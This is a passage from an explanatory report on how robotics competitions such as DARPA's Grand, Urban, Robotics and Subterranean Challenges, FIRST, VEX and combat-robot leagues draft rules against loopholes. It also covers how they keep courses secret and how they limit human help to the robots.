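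This warning has spread widely, most likely from the Robot Fighting League, an American association of event organizers. RoboGames' *Combat Robot Rules*, which draw on the League's standard ruleset, include it in nearly the same words. RoboJackets' *3lb Combat Robot Competition Rules* (2025), from a student club at Georgia Tech, repeat it and also credit the League. The warning reached Malaysia through Britain's Fighting Robot Association, whose rules are the basis for Pertandingan Robot Tempur Malaysia's *Combat Robot Build Rules & Guidelines* (2024).

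Under SPARC's warning, builders risk punishment if they surprise the organizers. A builder who asks in advance may be refused, but will find out before spending the money. DARPA gave its Grand Challenge teams similar advice. The winner had to certify that it had complied with every rule, so DARPA suggested that teams ask about questionable actions well before the race. It offered to keep proprietary questions from the other teams, which protected inventors but meant that the answers didn't clarify the rules for anyone else. FIRST publishes its answers for everyone, but declines to say whether a particular robot design is legal.

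VEX is less open to questions and tells students that if they have to ask whether an action would violate certain basic rules, the action is probably outside the spirit of the competition. This may discourage mischief, but it could also deter conscientious students from asking when they want to be sure.

VEX's "Use common sense" rule does make one useful distinction between actions, which are generally legal unless a rule prohibits them, and robot parts, which are illegal unless a rule permits them. Organizers can list the acceptable parts, but they can't list everything a student might do with a robot on a field. Limiting parts also means VEX has fewer rules to write. VEX admits that a hovering robot would create loopholes in many of its rules, but it tells teams not to worry because nobody can build one under its construction system. DARPA could not dismiss the hopping aircraft so easily,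 because its entrants could use almost any hardware they could afford.

### The case for each

Teams spend months on a design before a judge sees it. If the rules are literal, teams can check the design against the text themselves with a tape measure. Two volunteers who have never met are also much more likely to agree on a robot's height than on whether its behavior was egregious.

Literal rules protect inventors from officials who have fixed ideas about what a good robot looks like. If the 1979 micromouse rules had included an intent clause, IEEE Spectrum's judges could have refused the prize to the Moonlight Flash, even though its designers had good evidence that steering was harder than solving the maze. Vague rules also put scrupulous teams at a disadvantage, because they drop doubtful ideas that bolder teams build and enter, counting on officials' reluctance to turn them away.

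The argument for intent clauses is that a small committee writes the rules by a deadline, and then thousands of people can search them for gaps. Without an intent clause, every gap the committee missed stays open until it amends the rules, and a one-day contest leaves no time for that.

Intent clauses can also keep the rulebook short. FIRST's manual is more than 160 pages long, while the rules of the SubT final are about 35, though DARPA put much of SubT's technical detail in separate documents. In the FIRST manual, winners of its main award for mentors argue for fewer rules. They write that FIRST could cover almost any situation with rules and penalties, but they prefer an understandable game and ask teams not to use "strategies based on questionable behaviors".

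Intent clauses can also make rules more permissive. On an older rules page, the National Havoc Robot League (NHRL) tells builders, "Don't be a lawyer about it", and invites anyone with a design at the edge of the rules to come and explain why it should fight. The league expects to approve most of these designs, including some that an inspector would have to reject under a strictly literal reading.

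### When exact wording is worth the cost

Lawmakers face the same choice. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow contrasted a rule against driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a standard against driving at excessive speed. Drivers know the limit in advance under the rule, while under the standard a court decides afterwards whether a speed was excessive. Kaplow argued that a rule takes more work to write, because someone has to work out the right limit in advance, while a standard takes more work each time people try to follow it or a court applies it. Rules therefore require less work overall for conduct that comes up often, and standards require less for conduct that is rare or varies widely.

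For a contest, exact wording pays for itself when

extra drafting cost < (teams × saving per team) + (rulings × saving per ruling)

Suppose exact wording for one rule takes an extra 200 hours to write and test, and saves each team 15 minutes of wondering what the rule means. That would save 925 hours across FIRST's 3,700 teams, not counting referees' time, but only two hours across the eight teams in the SubT final.

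That comparison favours intent clauses for small contests, but it leaves out the time teams lose when they guess wrong. If vague wording led each of the eight SubT teams to spend a 40-hour week on a design that DARPA then rejected, they would lose 320 hours in total, and the exact rule would again be the better choice. A sponsor can avoid much of this loss by ruling on designs early. DARPA required every Grand Challenge team to submit a paper describing its vehicle by October 2003, five months before the race. It promised to respond within two weeks, and a team whose paper it rejected could try again until the deadline. Reviewing designs from thousands of entrants would be a huge job, which may be one reason FIRST does not do it in its question-and-answer system.

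Kaplow's test also requires forecasting how often the conduct will occur, which is difficult with loopholes because teams copy tactics that work, as the Battelle engineers did with wall following. An intent clause suits the first appearance of a tactic, when the organizers could not have described it in advance, but by the second appearance they know exactly what to forbid.

FIRST's G211 seems to be partway through this change. It has a general ban on egregious behavior, followed by a dozen examples. Some are precise, such as pinning an opponent for more than 15 seconds. Others are specific to the 2026 game, such as deliberately scoring a large quantity of fuel from the middle of the field. A referee who sees one of these no longer has to work out from first principles whether it is egregious.

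### How each goes wrong

A literal rule tends to need exceptions, and exceptions create new loopholes. FIRST limits how far a robot may extend beyond its frame. Without exceptions, the rule would punish a team whose robot had been hit and left with a broken arm hanging out, so FIRST excuses some over-extension caused by visible damage. A team could exploit this by fitting a part designed to break. In an explanatory note, FIRST warns that such a team will get no exception and will probably be penalized under rule G211 as well. But the notes carry less weight than the rules, and the rule refers only to "visible damage". Whether that includes planned damage is a matter of interpretation, which literal wording was supposed to avoid.

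The same exception can fail to protect an honest team. In one of FIRST's examples, a robot's ball collector jams in the extended position because of damage the referee cannot see. When the robot then extends in another direction to climb, its opponents receive 15 points. FIRST chose a test that referees can apply from the side of the field, so some unlucky teams will be penalized.

Intent clauses more often fail in borderline cases. For the Grand Challenge, DARPA banned vehicles that relied on crushing obstacles, and it promised that a pickup truck could handle or avoid every obstruction on the route. Driving over a small bush seems acceptable under that rule and driving through a wooden fence does not, but the line between them is unclear. A builder choosing tyres and ground clearance would have wanted to know where it was. A judge who drew it on race day, with $1 million at stake, would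 have known which team the decision helped.

Judges may have no way to see intent. In SubT, a blind guess and an honest second attempt reached the scoring server as the same kind of message, so a rule against "guessing in bad faith" would have been nearly impossible to enforce. DARPA's rule about reports from unexplored places worked better because officials could check whether teams followed it.

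Most contests end up combining exact wording with stated intent. NHRL (2025) asks builders to respect the spirit of the rules and discourages them from exploiting loopholes, but it also requires three-pound robots to move at 10 feet a minute or faster, and heavier ones at 20. These minimums are very low, at most four inches a second, and they settle ordinary cases without an argument.

Weapons are harder to measure. NHRL requires every robot to have an active weapon, and its staff can test a doubtful one. A builder might fit a feeble weapon that passes the test and then never use it, so NHRL also requires good faith in the testing and may disqualify a robot if its weapon appears never to have been meant for use. Lack of use is inconclusive evidence, since a weapon can also sit idle because the driver never got near the other robot. RoboJackets has inspectors test borderline weapons on an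 object that stands in for a three-pound robot, but still leaves the decision to their discretion.

### One rule, drafted three ways

Suppose an organizer sets out twenty barriers, each a metre high, along a track ten metres wide. The organizer wants vehicles that can detect the barriers and steer around them.

The literal draft reads:

> The judges will disqualify any vehicle that touches a barrier.

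A team builds a gantry with its wheels on the two edges of the track and its frame well above the barriers. It rolls straight down the course and wins. The gantry resembles DARPA's huge vehicle, but it touches nothing, so the judges have no grounds for removing it.

The second draft relies on intent:

> Vehicles must deal with the barriers intelligently. The judges may disqualify any vehicle that breaks the intent of this rule.

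The judges would probably disqualify the gantry. But another team has measured the course beforehand and stored a path around all twenty barriers. Its truck steers around each one with its cameras switched off, which looks like intelligent driving from the side of the track. A builder whose vehicle finds barriers by nudging them with a soft bumper won't know until the race whether the judges consider that intelligent.

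The mixed draft states the purpose and makes as much of it measurable as possible:

> This race tests whether a vehicle can detect barriers and steer around them. The judges will disqualify any vehicle that touches or passes over a barrier. The chief judge may also exclude a vehicle that completes the course without detecting the barriers. The chief judge will publish answers to questions about designs until one month before the race.

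The gantry and the soft bumper now each break an exact rule, and the bumper's builder can find this out by reading the rules. The truck with the stored path still complies with the exact part. The chief judge may exclude it, but first has to discover how it works. Covering the cameras for a trial run might not reveal this, because the team could program the truck to stop whenever the picture goes dark. Moving one barrier after the team has handed over the truck would be simpler. A truck following a stored path may well hit the barrier, and the judges can then disqualify it under the exact rule without deciding what anyone intended.

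## Keeping the test unknown until it is run

A team can store a path only for a course it already knows, so organizers can defeat stored paths without detecting them. They can keep the course secret until the programming is over or change it afterwards. DARPA used both methods between 2004 and 2021, but it began by giving teams the whole route and two hours to study it.

### Two hours in the desert

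The April 2003 rules for the first desert race gave only the region, between Los Angeles and Las Vegas. DARPA planned to hand out the exact route two hours before the start as a file of waypoints, map positions that, together with a boundary on each side, marked the corridor a vehicle had to stay inside. Three days before the race, New Hampshire Public Radio (2004) reported that teams would use the two hours to work out and program a route and would have no contact with their vehicles after the start.

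The secrecy was weak. The rules prohibited surveying the route only during those last two hours, so a team that guessed the route earlier could drive it. Guessing became easier when the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency that looks after public land, posted maps of the permitted routes on its website. In Team Overbot's archive, the maps are dated 1 January 2004, ten weeks before the race.

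Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, led by the roboticist William "Red" Whittaker, did far more preparation than anyone could have done in two hours. For the 2004 race, it mapped about 50,000 square miles around the likely corridor. For the 2005 race, its members drove nearly 3,000 miles through the Mojave with laser scanners. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, they combined the scans with satellite and aerial photographs in a 1.8-terabyte database.

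On the morning of the 2005 race, DARPA handed out 2,935 waypoints covering 132 miles. Thirteen route editors, three speed setters, three managers, a statistician and a strategist were waiting in the Red Team's mobile office near the start. Their software laid the waypoints over photographs, turned each corner into a curve and calculated a safe speed for it. It also capped speeds at limits the team had worked out in months of desert trials.

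The software then divided the route into segments, and a manager gave each one to an editor. The editors reshaped tight turns to follow the line a racing driver would take and moved the path away from cliff edges. They marked gates, washouts and underpasses "slow", and paved roads and dry lake beds "warp speed". At least four people reviewed every part of the route. Whittaker then chose finishing times for the team's two robots, 6.3 hours for H1ghlander and 7.0 for Sandstorm, and the software adjusted the speeds to match.

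If the 13 editors did all the reviewing, each checked about 40 miles of desert in under two hours. The robots still had to find the road and avoid obstacles, but people had already reviewed every bend. Many other teams loaded DARPA's file into their vehicles without changing it.

Team Overbot, a rival, thought all this work achieved little. Its *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005), written six weeks before the second race, called manual preplanning "not greatly helpful". Carnegie Mellon's vehicle had a preplanned route in 2004 and still crashed three times in eight miles. Overbot wrote that teams with detailed terrain data had tended to hit obstacles that were not on their maps.

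Overbot also thought DARPA's waypoints had made stored maps unnecessary, because in 2004 they followed the roads very closely. Only one vehicle, from a two-man operation called Team DAD, went more than seven miles without crashing that year. According to Overbot, its builders admitted privately that it was only following the line between waypoints as precisely as possible. If so, even teams with no editors could get a good part of the answer from the file. The 2005 file was detailed too, with a waypoint every 237 feet on average.

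Overbot complained that preplanning did not work, not that it was unfair. Two months after the 2005 race, the Red Team defended the method in a technical report that did not address Overbot directly. In *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) pointed out that good human drivers use what they know of a course to choose their speeds and lanes. They wrote that robots "do not yet do this without the benefit of preplanning". Both of the Red Team's robots had completed the course in about seven hours.

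That result counters Overbot's example from 2004, but it doesn't show how much the editors contributed. *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2006) reports that the Red Team had also tested its robots over more than 3,500 kilometres of desert trails before finishing the race. The Red Team also lost to Stanford's robot, Stanley. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, told Scientific American that one of Stanley's key advantages was software that sped the robot up when its camera saw smooth road ahead. The software could do this during the race without an editor.

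If robots could not yet choose their own speeds well, as the Red Team's defence implied, the people in the mobile office were supplying an ability that DARPA wanted the robots to have. The team broke no rule, and an army sending out driverless trucks would probably plan the route too. But DARPA could not tell from the finishing times how much of the driving skill belonged to the robots.

### A known map and an unknown mission

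For the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA gave the finalists a file containing a map of the course on 1 November, two days before the race. It held back a second file, which listed the order of the checkpoints a vehicle had to visit, until five minutes before that vehicle's launch. DARPA said it did this so that teams would know nothing about their missions in advance, "creating a truly autonomous driving test".

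Five minutes is too short for even a large group of people to edit the route. At the 2005 pace, thirteen people could have looked once at about 22 miles of it in that time, with no time left to load their changes into the vehicle.

Two days with the map, however, was long enough to prepare for almost any order. A course with 20 checkpoints, for example, has 20 × 19, or 380, possible journeys from one checkpoint to another. A team could work out a good route for each in advance and join the right ones together when the mission file arrived. The late file kept teams from perfecting one complete drive, but they could still learn the roads well. That probably did no harm, because human drivers usually have a map too, and DARPA was testing whether vehicles could handle traffic, not whether they could explore.

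The traffic was much harder to prepare for than the route. DARPA put thirty cars with professional drivers on the course along with the eleven robots. At a four-way stop, the right moment to move depends on which vehicle arrived first, and no team could know that before the race. In the qualifying tests, DARPA also blocked roads, so a robot had to recognize the obstruction, turn around and plan a new route.

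### Mapping on the first run

Robots in an underground search are supposed to find their own way, so a map gives away much more than it does on a city street. In 2018 a competitor in the Subterranean Challenge (SubT) reminded DARPA that a team in one of the agency's earlier programmes, LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Robots), had mapped the course on its first run and then used the map to score points on later runs. SubT would also send teams into the same tunnels more than once. The competitor added that even if the robots kept no map, the human operator would remember the place.

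The scoring in the early SubT events made this worse, because only a team's better run on each course counted. Suppose a team would normally score 8 on each of two runs, but could instead spend the first run mapping, for 2 points, and then score 12 on the second. Mapping raises the team's result from 8 to 12 if only the better run counts, but lowers it from 16 to 14 if the runs are added together. DARPA added them together in the preliminary round of the 2021 final. That discourages a team from giving up a run to make a map, but the team could still score 8 on the first run, keep the map it made along the way, and use it to score 12 on the second, for a total of 20.

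DARPA discouraged such maps rather than banning them, and its final rules described four measures to make them less useful.

The first was to close the site. Once DARPA had announced where an event would take place, teams could enter only for their scored runs. They couldn't survey the tunnels, test their radios there or train their software on pictures of the walls. The ban did not cover visits before the announcement, and teams still learned a great deal from a scored run.

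DARPA therefore planned to alter the course between runs by adding sections or obstacles, blocking passages, or moving the objects robots had to find. A team that relied on a map from an earlier run instead of its robot's sensors could then send the robot towards a passage that no longer existed, much as the desert teams with terrain data had hit obstacles missing from their maps.

If organizers change only part of the course, some old knowledge remains useful. Another competitor argued in 2018 that there was probably a limit to how much the course could change, and that old knowledge would still help "at least statistically". Suppose a team locates ten objects on its first run, and the organizers then move eight of them. If the team reports all ten old positions on its second run, it gains two points, or 0.2 points per report. That is twenty times the 0.01 points estimated earlier for a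 blind guess. DARPA's rule against reports from unexplored places would not prevent this if the robots had passed through the area again. The organizers would have to move every object to make the old list worthless, though that is easier than moving the walls.

DARPA had to keep the course the same throughout the prize round so that every team faced the same test. It therefore had to keep teams from learning about each other's runs. The supervisor and the pit crew, who launched and repaired the robots, had to stay in isolation and could not communicate with the rest of their team. They could not have phones or other personal electronics, and they could connect to their robots only by cable. DARPA monitored the radio spectrum and could disqualify a team for breaking these rules.

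Without the isolation, the last of the eight teams could have learned from the other seven where the objects were. DARPA also planned to show pictures from the teams' screens in its live broadcast, so a crew member with a phone might have been able to watch a rival find the objects. The isolation also made for a long day. If the hour-long runs followed one another on the same course, the last crew would have waited at least seven hours.

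Finally, DARPA put staff in the staging area to watch the supervisor, the crew and the team's main computer during each run. These observers might notice someone loading an old map or typing in coordinates from paper. They were much less likely to notice a map already stored in a robot, or a supervisor who sent a robot left at a junction because the left-hand passage had been productive the day before.

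This also suggests why DARPA chose not to ban prior knowledge. To enforce a ban, it would have had to inspect each robot's software, find out what the supervisor remembered, and decide which kinds of learning were acceptable. A team that found its cameras too sensitive to dust on the first run and adjusted them for the second was also using prior knowledge, but DARPA would presumably have wanted it to.

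### Hidden scenarios and averages

The virtual competition had no human supervisor, which removed most of these difficulties. Each team submitted one self-contained software package per round, and DARPA ran it in simulated environments, or scenarios, that the team had never seen. DARPA kept the scenarios, scores and logs secret until it announced the results. This is a *held-out test*, a term AI developers also use for test material that organizers keep from competitors until scoring.

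DARPA ran each package n times in each of m scenarios, and calculated

event score = (1/m) × Σᵢ [(1/n) × Σⱼ run scoreᵢⱼ]

where run scoreᵢⱼ is the score on repetition j of scenario i. In words, it averaged the repetitions within each scenario and then averaged the scenarios. With 20 objects in every scenario, the highest possible event score was 20.

Suppose there are four scenarios with five repetitions each. One team has written software that works reasonably well anywhere. Another has built its software around the layout of scenario 1, either by luck or through a leak. The table shows each team's average over the five repetitions.

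| Software | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Event score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Fitted to scenario 1 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.5 |

If DARPA had used only scenario 1, the fitted software would have won by 18 to 10. It would also have won on average over the first two scenarios, by 11 to 9, but narrowly lost over three, by 9 to 8.7. Repeating scenarios would not have changed this, because DARPA kept the objects in the same places every time it ran a given scenario. The fitted software would have scored about 18 on every run of scenario 1.

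Repeated runs do reduce the effect of luck. Suppose a program is equally likely to score 4 or 12 on any run, for an average of 8, and its rival always scores 9. The program has a 50 percent chance of winning a single run. To finish ahead over all 20 runs, it would need to score 12 at least 13 times, and the chance of that is about 13 percent.

For a fixed number of runs, new scenarios reduce luck more than repetitions do. Let A be the variance in a team's score that comes from how well a scenario happens to suit its robots, and B the variance between repetitions of the same scenario. Then

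variance of event score = A/m + B/(m × n)

Suppose A is 9 and B is 16, which correspond to typical swings of 3 and 4 points. Running four scenarios five times each gives the final score a variance of 3.05, or a typical swing of about 1.7 points. Running twenty scenarios once each takes the same number of runs and gives a variance of 1.25, or a typical swing of about 1.1 points. But somebody has to design each scenario, while a repetition needs only computer time.

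### What secrecy costs

Teams that can't practise on the course may fail for reasons the sponsor does not care about, such as misreading a file. For the 2004 race, DARPA offered to put up to 25 waypoints that a team chose into the official format, so the team could check that its vehicle read them correctly.

SubT went much further. In April 2019, before the first scored event, DARPA held a practice event in a mine for teams with physical robots, with a two-and-a-half-hour session in each half of the mine. DARPA did not expect to use that mine for the first competition, so practising there would not let teams map the test course in advance. Virtual teams received practice scenarios and some free computing time to run them. DARPA described these scenarios as the best indication of what the scored ones would be like.

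DARPA also published specifications for the objects teams would be looking for, with model numbers where it could, so that teams could buy the same items and train their software on them. It told teams to expect natural placements, such as an object lying on the ground or on a ledge. But it would not supply training pictures or tell teams the outer limits of the course.

This openness made the test narrower. A robot that has learned to recognize one model of backpack from hundreds of photographs may not recognize another, and people lost in a real cave would carry different models. SubT therefore gave better evidence about searching unfamiliar places than about recognizing unfamiliar objects. DARPA could have tested the second ability by keeping some object types secret, though a team that missed a secret object could fairly have complained that it hadn't been told what to look for.

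Changing the course also makes it harder to measure progress from year to year. In the 2004 desert race, only three vehicles went more than five miles, by Team Overbot's count. In 2005, five finished the 132-mile course. But the second race went through a different part of the desert, so part of the improvement may have come from easier ground. Easier ground is very unlikely to explain all of a difference that large, but a change of course could easily hide or exaggerate a smaller one.

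An organizer can get a better comparison by running old and new robots on the same course. SubT's virtual scenarios made this possible because DARPA planned to release them after each event, so a team could then run its new software on an old scenario. But the team may have been practising on that scenario for a year. To avoid this, an organizer could keep one scenario secret for several years and use it only for comparisons.

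Secrecy also gives losing teams a reason for suspicion. A hidden course may suit one team's robots, and its rivals cannot check this in advance. DARPA reduced the problem by describing the difficulties without revealing where they were. It warned virtual teams that some passages would be only about a metre high or wide, and that robots too big for them might be unable to reach large parts of a scenario. A team that still chose big robots could hardly accuse DARPA of setting a trap. After the event, teams received their logs and had 48 hours to dispute a score.

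Holding back the route until the last two hours favored teams that could afford to map the desert beforehand and staff an office on the day. The Red Team, for example, had scanned 3,000 miles. The five minutes' notice in 2007 left much less for a large staff to do, though a team could still spend money on preparation during the two days it had the map.

New courses are expensive to build. For the Urban Challenge, DARPA laid more than four miles of protective barriers at a former air base in California to create several test courses. It also fitted thirty traffic cars with safety cages, racing seats, fire systems, radios and tracking equipment. Much of the test's unpredictability came from these cars and their drivers.

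Rearranging one site is cheaper. Ten movable barriers, each open or closed, give 1,024 possible layouts, although some would cut off parts of the course. But a team that already knows the passages only has to check the ten barriers, and its robots can check most of them by driving up and looking. Rearrangement therefore works best between a team's first few runs, before the team has seen the whole site. After that, the organizer has to find a new site or rely on things that change during the run, such as the falling debris and moving walls that DARPA listed among SubT's possible hazards.

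## Stopping people, networks and simulators from doing the robot's work

A secret course is little use if an engineer can watch through the robot's cameras and steer, because the robot then earns points for what the engineer sees. To test autonomy, meaning how well a machine acts without a person directing it, organizers have to control what reaches the robot from outside, including advice from people, work done by other computers and, in a simulated contest, information that no real robot could have.

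Organizers can ban this help or penalize it. A ban works best when they control every channel through which help could reach the robot. In SubT's virtual competition, DARPA ran the teams' software itself and refused to score any entry that needed commands from outside. The rule needed little policing because team members had no connection to their software during a scored run.

Banning human operators would have defeated the purpose of the Robotics Challenge. When DARPA (2014) announced the finals, it promised the prize to the team that best demonstrated "human-supervised robot technology for disaster response". People were supposed to give orders, but DARPA wanted robots that needed fewer and broader orders. RoboCup (2026) similarly defines autonomy in its rescue league rules as reducing the operator's mental load and working dependably with "minimal operator intervention".

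When the rules allow some help, organizers have to attach a penalty to it, in time, points or data. If the penalty is too small, teams will use help whenever the robot hesitates. But teams with weak robots may score nothing if it is too large, and the organizers then learn little about them.

### A budget for data

DARPA first penalized teams for helping the robot in the Virtual Robotics Challenge of June 2013, where teams sent commands over the internet to a simulated humanoid called Atlas. DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012), a draft from the previous November, listed three planned tasks: driving a small vehicle, walking over rough ground and connecting a hose. The draft ranked teams first by how much of the tasks they completed, then by how little data they exchanged with the robot, and then by time. DARPA called data volume a surrogate for "autonomy", or what this report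 calls a proxy.

The order of the criteria would have had odd effects. If two teams had completed every task, one that took 29 minutes per run and used 49 megabits in all would have beaten one that took ten minutes per run and used 50. But if the faster team had completed slightly more of the tasks than the slower one, it would have won however much data it used. Teams therefore had no reason to save data unless they were sure of completing every task, and then they had reason to work slowly if that saved data.

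By the time of the event, DARPA had set a data limit for each run. DARPA (2013) reports that these limits ranged from 60 to 900 megabits, and that every message and its reply took at least half a second. If the draft's limit of 30 minutes per run still applied, the data limits would allow averages of about 33 to 500 kilobits a second.

DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Technical Guide* (2012), also a draft, had proposed limiting the speed of the link instead, to between 32 and 1,000 kilobits a second. The lowest average data rate is almost the same under both plans, but the operator's work is different. At 32 kilobits a second, a one-megabit picture takes about half a minute to arrive. A budget of 60 megabits lets the operator have the picture at once, but allows fewer than 60 such pictures in the whole run. The budget also rewards finishing quickly, because a team that takes ten minutes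 can receive pictures three times as often as one that takes thirty.

A traffic budget works only if the meter counts the traffic it is meant to limit. The draft guide let a team use any number of computers at its own end, including rented ones, but the metered link separated all of them from the simulator. A team could therefore have many machines study a picture, but sending them the picture counted against its budget. The computer that stood in for the robot's onboard computer was on the simulator's side of the link, and traffic between the two was not counted.

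Even an accurate data meter doesn't measure how much thinking the operator does. A team with a better way of compressing pictures would use less data and look more autonomous, though its operator might be making the same decisions. A command such as "turn left" also uses almost no data, even if the person who sent it spent five minutes deciding.

### Blackouts

DARPA switched to physical robots for the Trials in December 2013 and degraded their connections to their operators for part of the time. At worst, according to Communications of the ACM, teams had only 100 kilobits a second of bandwidth and a delay of half a second. The better half of the field still made substantial progress under those conditions, more than the organizers had expected. If the aim was to force operators to give up direct control, the degradation was too mild for the best teams.

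*Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the equipment for disrupting the links, describes two channels between the operators and the robot at the June 2015 finals. The slow one carried commands and basic monitoring data in both directions at 9,600 bits a second and was always on. The fast one carried pictures and 3D scans from the robot to the operators at up to 300 megabits a second. The fast channel worked normally while the robot drove, got out of the vehicle, opened the door and, at the end, climbed the stairs. During the four indoor tasks, it worked for one second at a time between blackouts.

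| Event | Limit on data | Delays and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual contest, June 2013 | 60 to 900 megabits per run | Half a second for a message and its reply |
| Trials, December 2013 | 100 kilobits a second in degraded minutes | Half a second of latency in degraded minutes |
| Finals, June 2015, indoor tasks | 9,600 bits a second, plus one-second bursts at 300 megabits a second | Blackouts of up to 30 seconds, ending after 45 minutes |

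Robohub's guide to the finals, written before the event, listed the longest outage as one minute. IWL's figure of 30 seconds is probably what teams experienced, because IWL staff helped run the network.

One burst could carry 300 megabits, five times the smallest data budget for a whole run in the 2013 virtual contest. The slow channel would have needed 8.7 hours to send the same amount. Even with 30-second blackouts, the fast channel averaged nearly ten megabits a second. Operators in the finals received far more data than in the virtual contest, but they could not watch the robot move. They saw a detailed picture, chose a command, and might wait half a minute to see what the robot had done.

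The slow channel hardly limited the commands. IWL's example of a command, "move forward two inches", is 23 characters, or 184 bits, so the channel could have carried about fifty a second, ignoring message overhead. The blackouts slowed this kind of control because a careful operator would want to see the result of each step before ordering the next. With 30-second gaps, twenty steps would take about ten minutes and move the robot just over a metre. If the robot could carry out "go to the valve" by itself, the operator needed only one picture and one command.

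Teams also adapted to the network. Some made a full set of pictures and scans small enough to send in a third of a second and sent it three times a second, so that at least one complete set would fit into the next burst whenever it began. Others sent small test messages until one got through, then used the slow channel to ask the robot for data. This worked only if the slow channel was almost empty, because if a second's worth of messages was already waiting, the burst would end before the request arrived.

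IWL noticed that teams had fitted their code to this event's pattern of blackouts. DARPA kept the timing of the bursts secret, but every burst lasted exactly one second, and communications in a damaged building would not be so regular. Varying their length would have made this tailoring less useful. The tailoring was fairly harmless, though, since software that gets a picture through a brief gap in coverage would also be valuable in a real disaster.

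DARPA's equipment also discarded any data still queued when a blackout began. Otherwise, operators could have received a last picture during the blackout. The queue could hold 256 full packets. At 1,500 bytes each, a common maximum, that is about three megabits, which the slow channel would have taken more than five minutes to carry.

The blackouts grew shorter during a run and stopped after 45 minutes, so a team stuck indoors could wait for a clear view and then steer by hand. This probably let some weaker teams complete a task they would otherwise have missed, but two robots with the same score might have had very different amounts of help. It made no difference to Team KAIST's winning run, which took less than 45 minutes. KAIST had written its software for low bandwidth, according to The Robot Report.

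Robohub reported that in the finals the robots handled basic actions such as walking and grasping, while people in a garage across the fairground still made all the high-level decisions. IWL observed that the more successful robots tended to send and receive the least data, and suggested that they were more autonomous. That is plausible, but failure may also have increased the traffic, because operators check on a robot more often and send it more commands when it gets into trouble. IWL was also describing the effect of its own product.

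### The price of picking a robot up

People can also help a robot physically. According to Robohub (2014), robots at the Trials had safety tethers, power cords and wired network connections, all of which DARPA removed for the finals. A robot on a safety tether can risk a bad step because the tether will catch it.

DARPA discouraged physical intervention in the Trials through scoring. Each of the eight tasks was worth four points, and a team earned one of the four by finishing the task without anyone touching the robot. In the finals, a team instead lost ten minutes of its hour if people had to reset its robot.

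RoboCup's rescue league imposes a much lighter penalty. Under RoboCup (2025), people may carry a stuck robot back to the end zone it last left for a two-minute penalty, and the trial then continues. The league allows this so that every team gets some measurable success. It also restricts talking to the operator during a trial, so that a teammate watching the robot cannot give directions.

The size of the penalty affects how much a team gains from building a robot that can recover by itself. Suppose a robot falls twice in a run and needs three minutes to get up each time. If each rescue carries a ten-minute penalty, getting up unaided saves 14 minutes. If the penalty is two minutes, getting up unaided takes two minutes longer than calling for help, unless the walk back from the end zone is long. The shorter penalty suits a league that wants many trials and a lot of data from each, while the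 longer one suits a sponsor who expects to send robots where nobody can follow.

SubT had no fixed penalty for repairs. Team members could not enter the course, but they could repair a robot or change its battery once it had come back to the staging area outside the entrance. The team lost the time the robot spent travelling. A robot 300 metres in, moving at half a metre a second, needed ten minutes to get out and another ten to get back to the same point. The team could not repair a robot that was unable to make the trip out.

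### One supervisor underground

Rock already disrupts radio links underground, so DARPA did not build a machine to do it for the physical SubT robots. It told a competitor in 2018 that it had no plans to limit communications artificially. It did not ban remote driving or cables either, though it warned that neither was likely to get a team far in a large, changing course.

Instead, DARPA limited the number of people. Only one human supervisor could see what the robots saw and send them commands, and nobody could take over from that person during the run. With eight robots and an hour, the supervisor had an average of seven and a half minutes for each, including time spent checking possible finds. This shortage of attention is why MARBLE's supervisor, as described earlier, missed information the robots had already sent about objects.

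The limit would have meant little if the supervisor could have shared the pictures with colleagues elsewhere. DARPA barred the internet, cloud computing and phone calls during runs, on the grounds that rescuers often lack them after a disaster. That is a good reason, and the ban also protected the test. With a connection, a hundred people could have searched the video for backpacks, and the score would have measured how many helpers the team had.

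The pit crew was a harder problem. Up to four more people worked in the staging area, launching and repairing robots and changing their software. Letting them see the map would have given the team five supervisors instead of one.

DARPA dealt with this by dividing information into two kinds. *Status data* came mainly from sensors that measure the robot itself, such as its battery level or the tilt of its body. *Course data* came mainly from sensors that look outward, such as cameras and laser scanners, and included anything about maps or objects. The supervisor could have both. The crew could see status data on a wired display but could not touch the supervisor's computer. They could also see data that the robots' outward-looking sensors recorded inside the staging area, because they needed it for calibration.

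Some data did not fit neatly into this division. In 2021 a team asked about readings from an inertial measurement unit, a device that senses acceleration and turning. DARPA allowed the crew to see the current reading but not a record of past ones. A single reading shows only how the robot is turning or accelerating at that moment, but a computer can use a record of those readings to work out the robot's path through the tunnels. DARPA also ruled out position estimates that used cameras, even when they appeared as plain numbers.

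Competitors proposed several other ways of getting information, and DARPA refused most of them:

- A crew member could not use a phone to pick up radio signals from objects on the course.
- A crew member connected by cable to a robot in the staging area could not read updates that other robots were sending to it.
- A team could not use the emergency-stop receiver, which DARPA required on its robots, to carry simple commands or signals that a robot was still working.

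When writing rules, it is easy to overlook the organizers' safety equipment, which was itself a radio link into the course. A limit on the teams' own radios would not have covered it. Citing safety and fairness, DARPA called using this link "outside the spirit of the program", but it allowed teams to fit separate radios of the same type.

Safety staff could also have become extra drivers. A team's safety officer could help a drone take off and could stop any robot in an emergency. But if the officer stopped a robot inside the course, DARPA required that robot to stay inactive for the rest of the run, so a team that used its officer to save a robot from a cliff could not keep using it. The supervisor, by contrast, could stop a robot and start it again.

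The rules banned the crew from seeing the course but let them talk with the supervisor as much as they liked, which left one loophole. A supervisor could describe a blurry red shape and ask four colleagues what it might be, or complain that a drone kept refusing narrow gaps, and a programmer could then change the software on the next drone before it left. DARPA could hardly have banned conversation between people who were trying to launch robots safely. But describing a picture aloud is slow, and it used up the supervisor's time, which the team had least of.

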